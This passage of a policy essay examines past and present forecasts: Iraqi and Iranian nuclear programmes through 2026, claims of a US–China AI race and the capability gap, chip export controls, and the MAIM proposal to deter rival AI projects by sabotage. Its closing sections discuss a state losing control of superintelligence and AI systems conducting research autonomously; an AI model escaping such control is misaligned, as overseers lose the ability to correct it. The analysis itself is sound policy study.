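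This reasoning made the conclusion very hard to disprove. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that Iraq has a hidden programme and believes such a programme would escape detection nine times in ten. Finding nothing should lower the estimate only to 78 per cent. But if inspectors on the ground would miss the programme three times in ten, finding nothing should lower it to about 55 per cent. The original estimate may have been reasonable, but the inspectors' work between November and March should have changed it much more than the lack of evidence from the previous four years had.

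Saddam also contributed to the mistake. According to Duelfer, Saddam had destroyed his chemical weapons in 1991, partly in secret, so he could not later prove it. He hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, and he wanted Iran to stay unsure about what he had. The Americans were therefore partly right about his long-term wishes, but they justified the 2003 invasion by claiming that he already had weapons and active programmes.

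### Forecasts of an Iranian bomb

Iran was the neighbour Saddam was trying to deter, and people had been predicting an Iranian bomb since well before the invasion of Iraq.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament | Iran could produce a bomb in three to five years |
| 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israeli foreign minister | Iran would have nuclear warheads by 1999 |
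| January 1995 | American and Israeli officials, in the New York Times | Iran might have a bomb in about five years |
| November 2007 | US intelligence agencies, in an NIE | Iran could probably make enough uranium for a bomb some time between 2010 and 2015 |
| January 2011 | Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Mossad | Iran would not have a bomb before 2015 |
| September 2012 | Netanyahu, as prime minister, at the UN | By the summer of 2013 Iran could be months or weeks from having enough uranium for a bomb |
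| June 2025 | Netanyahu | Iran could build a bomb within a year, perhaps within months |

By December 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb. This refutes Peres's forecast that Iran would have weapons by a particular date, but not most of the other forecasts, which described only what Iran could do. Dagan's forecast was right. The NIE's forecast of enrichment capability was also reasonable, since by 2013 American officials thought Iran could make enough material for one bomb within a few months. But Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo includes Iran among the countries whose nuclear capabilities American intelligence overestimated.

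Enriching uranium becomes easier as the enrichment level rises, so a country can get close to a bomb without deciding to build one. Only about 7 atoms in every 1,000 of natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 60 per cent enrichment, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993. To go from there to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, it has to remove only about four more. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021. To make a bomb, it would still have to turn the uranium into metal, shape it and build a working device, and its leaders would have to order all this.

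In 2005, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In their 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, they judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing weapons and secretly enriching uranium in autumn 2003, although it was still enriching uranium openly. They had moderate confidence that the weapons work had not resumed by mid-2007. Critics suspected the agencies of overcorrecting for their mistakes on Iraq, but a later IAEA investigation mostly supported their findings. The IAEA reported in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. It found no credible sign of weapons work after that.

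On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that US intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one since suspending the programme in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were discussing a bomb more openly. Both findings were relevant to whether to attack Iran, but supporters mostly cited the uranium and opponents mostly cited the lack of a decision to build a weapon.

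### Whether pressure delayed a bomb

There is a good case that outside pressure explains why Iran did not build a nuclear weapon. The 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate attributed Iran's halt of its weapons programme in 2003 mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. Later, American and Israeli hackers used a computer worm to wreck about a thousand centrifuges, Israel killed Iranian scientists, and sanctions damaged the economy. After Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the UN in 2012, Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the amount he had warned about. Under a 2015 agreement, it gave up almost all its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. It began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, a year after President Trump withdrew from it.

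On this view, the alarming forecasts were useful because they led to pressure that stopped them from coming true. But pressure is a weak explanation for why the earliest ones failed. Iran had no bomb by 1999, before most of the sabotage and sanctions, although the United States had by then persuaded Russia and China not to sell Iran certain equipment. The forecasters seem to have overestimated Iran's technical ability and assumed that it was working as fast as it could.

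Iran may also have halted its weapons work in 2003 because it no longer faced Saddam Hussein, who had been its most dangerous enemy when the work began. The American invasion that spring may have frightened Iran into stopping, but by overthrowing Saddam it also removed one of Iran's best reasons for continuing.

After 2021, capability was no longer the main obstacle to an Iranian bomb. By 2024, American officials thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a week or two, but they saw no sign of an order to build one. Khamenei may have held back because he feared an attack, because he thought being close to a bomb was enough, or because he objected to nuclear weapons on religious grounds. Only the first reason would count as a success for pressure. The evidence suggests that sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy did slow Iran's enrichment at various times, and that many forecasts were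 wrong because they treated the ability to build a bomb as a decision to build one.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Israeli officials described the attack as pre-emptive, although they did not claim that a nuclear attack was imminent. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. When a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said that he didn't care what she had said and that he thought Iran had been very close to having a nuclear weapon.

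Trump declared the sites completely destroyed. Within days, reporters learned of an early, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had probably set Iran back only by months (BBC's *US strikes did not destroy Iran nuclear programme, says intelligence assessment*). The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Israeli officials thought the damage was much greater, and told Axios that the enriched uranium lay under rubble at Isfahan and Fordow (Axios' *Israeli officials see "significant" damage to Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025)), but they could not say whether Iran would be able to recover it.

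Five months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security called the damage extensive and in many cases catastrophic. The institute also listed two important sites that nobody had attacked, including a tunnel complex near Natanz known as Pickaxe Mountain.

These assessments disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different tasks. Rebuilding three enrichment plants could take years, but building one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent would need only a small plant and some competent engineers. Before the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

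The strikes added roughly six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to do so. The delay could be valuable if other governments saw the work begin and used the extra months to stop it. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, so those governments are less likely to see the work begin.

### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating. A few days earlier, Trump had said that Iran had restarted the nuclear programme he had called obliterated. He also wanted to overthrow the government and punish it for killing thousands of protesters, so the nuclear forecast was only one of several reasons for this war. The first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz,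 which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

This much larger war made little difference to the nuclear forecast. In May, American intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. The News reported that the estimate had not changed because the attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets. It also reported that setting Iran back much further might require destroying or removing its highly enriched uranium.

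A ceasefire began in April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA expected inspections to resume. But the ceasefire broke down in July, and the 60 days set aside for negotiations ended on 17 August without an agreement.

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. That is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In a report of 1 September 2026 the agency said it could not establish how much there is now, in what form, or where (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November it told its members that it was "increasingly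 concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The only site it had inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)).

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while Trump is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of stonewalling. Iran may be hiding a weapons effort, or it may fear that inspectors' findings would help American planners choose targets. Its refusal is consistent with both explanations, so treating it as proof of a bomb programme would repeat the reasoning used about Iraq in 2002. Ruling out a weapons programme could also be a mistake, because Iraq began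 a secret one after the Osirak raid.

Braut-Hegghammer warned of this danger in 2011, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. She thought an attack was most likely to backfire against a country, such as Iran, that could already enrich uranium but whose leaders had not agreed to build a bomb. Whether she was right depends on the decisions of Iran's new leaders. For more than twenty years, American forecasts had relied on judging the intentions of one man, Khamenei. His son Mojtaba has succeeded him, and nobody outside the leadership yet knows whether the old ban on building a weapon still holds.

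In November 2026 Trump was considering further strikes, and Iran refused to send its uranium abroad under any deal (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 6 December Iran's official news agency quoted the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that "the path of diplomacy is not closed", but that Iran was better prepared for a war than it had been for the last one (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

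## Claims that the United States and China are in an AI race

Outsiders can estimate China's AI capabilities more easily than inspectors can find Iran's uranium, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download and test. But testing a model shows only what its makers can do today. People who say that the United States is in a race with China usually also mean that China is trying to reach AGI first, that it is close to doing so, that whoever gets there first will gain a lasting advantage, and that some particular American policy would stop China from being first.

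Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Chinese companies might reach AGI first by steadily improving their products, without any national effort to beat the Americans. China might be trying hard to reach AGI first and still be years away. If a lead in AI disappears within months, it matters much less who holds it. A ban on selling chips to China could fail or be unnecessary, whichever of the other claims are true.

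### Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

The best evidence that China is trying to compete comes from its companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has also told interviewers that AGI is his goal. The government also has a plan, issued by the State Council in 2017, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that top Chinese leaders want faster development and technological self-reliance.

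However, none of the official goals is AGI. When Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo about AI in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and software, but he also wanted AI directed towards practical uses. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing power, which suggests that he was not running a crash programme.

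Chinese companies are also spending less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres in a single year. Chinese companies may be spending less because they cannot buy the chips they want, so the difference is better evidence of what they can do than of what they would like to do.

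Several analysts think China is competing for something other than reaching AGI first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American focus on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones, each strong enough to change what AI costs. If they are right, China could win much of the world market without reaching AGI first.

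In an essay called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and then to lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are mostly missing from AI development, and that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying on AI comes from American technology companies, which know more about the technology than the officials they advise and gain from policies aimed at a foreign rival, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap debate.

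Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument explains where the claim of a race came from better than it shows that the claim is false. American companies could have a selfish reason to make the claim even if it is true. A Chinese programme could also be secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was for two decades. Looking for huge factories, as British intelligence did in Germany, would not help much to find it, since the data centres for an AGI programme would look much like those for an online shopping business.

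Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, as their American competitors do, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has organised an effort to build it before the United States does. That could change, and Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race might itself persuade China to join one.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The frontier gap is how long one country's best models lag behind the other's. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one capability index, on which every leading model since 2023 has been American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and reported them in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), measures models' hacking skill, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably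 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by counting the days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) compares Kimi with its closed rivals on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index. Chinese state media prefer percentages, as in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

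| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026, "broadly held" in December | Best open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
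| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public proprietary models | 93 days |
| EconoTimes, 4 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top closed models on the Intelligence Index | 11 to 12 points |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | About 3 per cent |

At the end of 2026, the best public Chinese models appeared to be three to eight months behind the best public American ones. The gap has probably narrowed. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. AISI's latest estimate of the open-weight gap in hacking is also shorter than the six to ten months it estimated for most of 2025.

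The figures of three to eight months describe how far China is behind the American frontier, not how far it is from AGI, and nobody knows how close that frontier is to AGI.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about which dates to use when measuring the gap. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the American model whose score it matched. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after the Anthropic release. Raschka's method, which counts from the American release to the present day, would give 93 days on 3 December, although neither model had changed. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, then drops.

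Rankings of AI models can change within months as companies release new ones. Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July, according to ABC News, and ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3's successor had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Someone who checked in July or October would have had a very different impression from someone who checked in September.

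The choice of tests matters more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models, but on CAISI's own tests it scored level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on one test and found that DeepSeek had not misreported them. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and two of them used questions that were not public. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

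| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 71 |

DeepSeek did worst on tests with unpublished questions and on hacking. Its developers may have chosen tests that it does well on, or the model may have fit the well-known tests too closely. In either case, a company's own comparison is an unreliable measure of the gap between American and Chinese models.

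CAISI combined its results with a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then rescaled ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where GPT-5.5 had an even chance, DeepSeek would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time, which is a much larger gap than "eight months behind" suggests.

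Percentages are harder still to interpret. On GPQA-Diamond the two models were only six points apart, but DeepSeek made two and a half times as many mistakes. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10 to 15 per cent in the year before June 2026. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, relies on a Stanford report to say that the gap fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent over the thirteen months to early 2025. These figures cannot be read as a single trend, because they come from different tests and China did not fall far behind in between.

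A developer's broad list of tests can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. In July, Moonshot published test results for Kimi K3. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, the American and British institutes published their tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

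Comparing open-weight models is also only an indirect way to compare countries. Raschka's count would omit a Chinese model whose weights stayed private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, further behind than Kimi, even though the frontier itself was American.

These measures all leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true gap is wider than the public one if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, and narrower if the reverse is true. A government that wanted to know who was closer to AGI would care most about the unreleased models.

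In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a better one. The United States has accused Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". To the extent that they do, their models' scores overstate the companies' ability to advance without a better model to imitate. Japanese companies ran into this problem when they moved from matching IBM's computers to the Fifth Generation project. Distillation cannot explain all of the Chinese companies' progress, because they have also had to find ways to train and run good models cheaply. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons.

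Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has enough chips to run ten times as many copies, that country is more powerful, whether it uses them for office work, hacking or AI research. American companies have far better access to advanced chips, so the gap in usable AI may be larger than the gap in scores.

### Whether the first to arrive would keep its lead

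A gap of a few months is alarming or reassuring only to those who believe it could become permanent. Amadori and colleagues call this belief the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that progress speeds up and the leader's advantage grows. They expect the leader then to use its better AI to develop weapons or defences that no rival can counter, and to be able to force the others to stop.

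In the first step, the leader could pull away even if the gap in months stayed the same. If China stayed three months behind while AI made research ten times as fast, then after three months at that speed the American lead would amount to thirty months of progress at today's pace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea, had this in mind when he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

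But in this example, China reaches the same point three months later. The leader would have to do something irreversible in that time, such as disarming a nuclear power or building an industrial lead that nobody could close. Fearon doubts that even AGI could overcome well-protected nuclear forces, and new weapons take time to test and build however quickly someone designs them. Rendall and colleagues also mention the objection that spies could steal the leader's models and make its advantage brief. A rival that believed in the dominance doctrine might also attack or sabotage the leader's project before it succeeded.

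Leads in AI have not lasted so far. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. ABC News reported that by September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all had new models ahead of Kimi K3, and a month later Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook some of them.

That is decent evidence about ordinary progress, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research itself, because believers in the doctrine expect the pattern to break at that point. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the race story is mostly a fiction, accepts that such a break is plausible. The claim that an advantage would last is therefore the hardest to test, and the case for drastic action depends on it most.

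### How earlier forecasts have done

Some forecasts about the AI race are old enough to have been tested. The best-known official warning came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had already lost the contest with China.

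Others underestimated China. In May 2024 Schmidt said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead in AI, which he called an eternity. Six months later he told a Harvard audience that China had caught up remarkably in that time. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and American technology shares fell sharply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay defending export controls. OpenAI also warned the government about China in March. More recently Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall further behind.

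| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | China could overtake the US as AI leader if trends did not change | About 2031 | Open; American models still lead |
| October 2021 | Chaillan | The US has no fighting chance; it is "already over" | 15 to 20 years | Wrong about 2021; the rest is open |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Companies that lead in 2025–26 will have an advantage that rivals cannot close later | After 2026 | Looks wrong so far |
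| May 2024 | Schmidt | The US is two or three years ahead | Then current | Wrong; R1 was 130 days behind eight months later |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | 2027 | Open |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than nearly all people at nearly everything is most likely in 2026–27; without millions of chips, China will not have it at first | 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | 2030 | Open; describes intent |
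| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind | Not stated | Open |

Schmidt's estimate of May 2024 was the most clearly wrong, and it underrated China. The widest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 was 14 months, well short of two years. Schmidt had led the commission that raised the alarm in 2021, so he was not unusually ignorant or complacent. He may have been thinking of chips and money, where the American lead was larger, or he may not have known how good DeepSeek was. His change from "an eternity" to "caught up" within six months resembles the American estimates of Soviet missiles, which went from too high to too low.

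Most of the other forecasts cannot be judged yet, and some may never be. The commission said that China could take the lead if current trends did not change, and the United States then changed them by restricting chip exports. If China is still behind in 2031, the commission's supporters will be able to argue that this is because the United States heeded the warning. The period covered by Chaillan's warning has up to fifteen years left.

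### Chip export controls

The most important preventive action that race claims have justified is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. The United States had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it must maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips. The government said its main concern was the Chinese military. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for China that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek says it used these to train the model behind R1. The government restricted these chips too in October 2023 and added more restrictions in 2024.

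The Trump administration has since both tightened and loosened the restrictions. In April 2025 it blocked sales of one of the chips Nvidia makes for China, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In September 2026 restrictions still kept China from buying some of the most advanced chips and the machines to make them. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Supporters of the sales argue that selling the chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slows the growth of Chinese chip makers.

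Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This is some evidence that the controls have worked, since he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. The same newsletter mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers have moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, a sign both that the controls can be evaded and that Chinese buyers will go to some trouble to do so.

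The frontier gap has not obviously widened in the four years since the controls began, and by several measures it has shrunk. This does not show that the controls failed, as critics conclude, because the gap might have closed altogether without them. Nobody can observe how China would have done if it could buy as many chips as it liked, just as nobody can observe what the Russian army would have been in 1917 without the war. The controls may also matter more later, if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI researchers at once. This was the core of Amodei's argument after the release of R1. He argued that a clever Chinese company could do well with tens of thousands of chips, but that the decisive systems would need millions.

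The controls also gave Chinese leaders a much stronger reason to fund technological self-reliance, which they had wanted since well before 2022. When American officials now cite China's efforts to make its own chips as proof that it is racing, they are partly describing a response to their own policy. This is an example of the security dilemma, and it makes China's intentions harder to infer from its behaviour.

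### A new Manhattan Project and the case against regulation

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. That claim has the weakest public evidence. The Manhattan Project is also a less helpful analogy than the commission may have thought, because the project began as a race against a German programme that hardly existed.

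The proposal would have made more sense as an answer to a different claim, that the first country to build AGI will dominate whether or not its rival is trying to build it. If China were not trying, the United States would still want to be first, but it would have less need to hurry and more time to find out whether AGI was safe. Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 also used the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

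Race claims have had more influence on regulation. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose an arms race to China, according to Abiri, a law professor at Peking University. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice-President Vance said that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". OpenAI made its warning about 2030, and Google a similar one, in letters advising the White House on its plan for AI. Both companies would have to obey any new rules.

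According to Abiri, this argument works only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three claims. His strongest objection is to the first, since the frontier gap has never been longer than 14 months and a safety law might remain in force for decades. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine can answer that a lead of a few months might be enough, but they would still need to show that a given rule delays companies by months. Requiring a company to test a model for a week or report a serious accident probably does not cause that much delay.

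Selling H200 chips to Chinese companies would seem to help China more directly than most safety rules would. A government that allows the sales but cites the race as a reason to oppose safety rules is giving the forecast of a Chinese advantage more weight in the second decision than in the first. It may have a consistent reason, such as a belief that American companies' revenue is what wins the race, but it is fair to ask the government to state that reason.

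### The argument over slowing down in 2026

For several years, Amodei has connected safety with staying ahead of China. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that democracies could use superior AI to gain a "durable advantage" over autocracies. In September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down. But he wanted democracies to slow only as much as they could while keeping their lead over China, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times that draws on Reuters. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so this condition also suits its business.

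Trump answered on 13 September. He compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who described things that would not happen, but accepted the need for some guardrails. He said that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins AI wins. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called losing the American edge a national security threat and said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety.

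Amodei and Trump disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both assume that a lead over China is worth a great deal. Amodei also thinks a lead would give the United States room to slow down. Aschenbrenner had made the same point in 2024, writing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to get safety right.

How long American companies could pause without losing their lead depends on whose estimate of the lead is right. If they stopped for six months and Chinese companies carried on at their current pace, the eight-month gap that CAISI found would shrink to two months. Raschka's 93-day gap would close after about three months, and China would be ahead for the rest of the pause. But Chinese companies might slow down. If half their progress comes from distilling American models, closing a three-month gap would take six months once there was nothing new to copy. Anyone who accuses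 Chinese companies of mass distillation should therefore be less afraid of a pause than someone who thinks they make all their progress themselves, though few of the accusers seem to have noticed this.

The Chinese government rejected the Americans' framing. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing AI. His statement doesn't show whether China is racing, because a government that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down would say the same thing as one that was not racing. An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is a little more informative, because he was writing about dangers to China rather than answering Amodei. He warned that AI could threaten the country's political system, and he named Claude and GPT as models that could help people find and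 exploit flaws in software.

Chen's article suggests that Chinese officials worry about advanced AI, which is necessary for any agreement to slow down, but it does not show that they would keep one. A minister who believes that American models threaten the Communist Party has as much reason to want a better Chinese model as to want limits on American ones. Rendall and colleagues think both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because the winner might lose control of what it had built. Any claim that Xi and Trump share this view is, for now, a forecast about their intentions.

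## Proposals to stop a rival's AI project by sabotage or attack

If the United States and China cannot trust each other to slow down, each could try to stop the other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the threat of such force to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return.

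Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of what it had built, and might be able to disarm its rivals and dictate terms if it kept control. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it could finish, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to start. They think this deterrent needs no treaty, because AI projects are already easy to spy on and damage, and both governments only have to recognise the situation.

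They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect governments to break because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They also reject the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission recommended in 2024. They argue that satellites could easily find the project's site and that China would not wait for the United States to finish.

They cite two precedents: the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States made plans in the early 1960s to attack China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack. These cases show that people consider preventive attacks when they fear a rival's new weapon, but not that governments go through with them. Israel did bomb Iraq's reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

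For the threat to work, a government has to detect the project, recognise that it is nearing a dangerous threshold, be able to halt it, and keep the response limited. Its rival also has to believe all this in advance.

### Detecting the project and recognising the threshold

Large data centres are hard to hide, but their exteriors reveal little about their purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.

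They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI only assists. In practice the boundary is blurred, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a process are arguably already visible in the work of coding agents at AI companies. A government that waited for clear proof might also wait too long. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, an intelligence service that took six weeks to notice and confirm the change would be behind by almost fourteen months of progress at today's pace.

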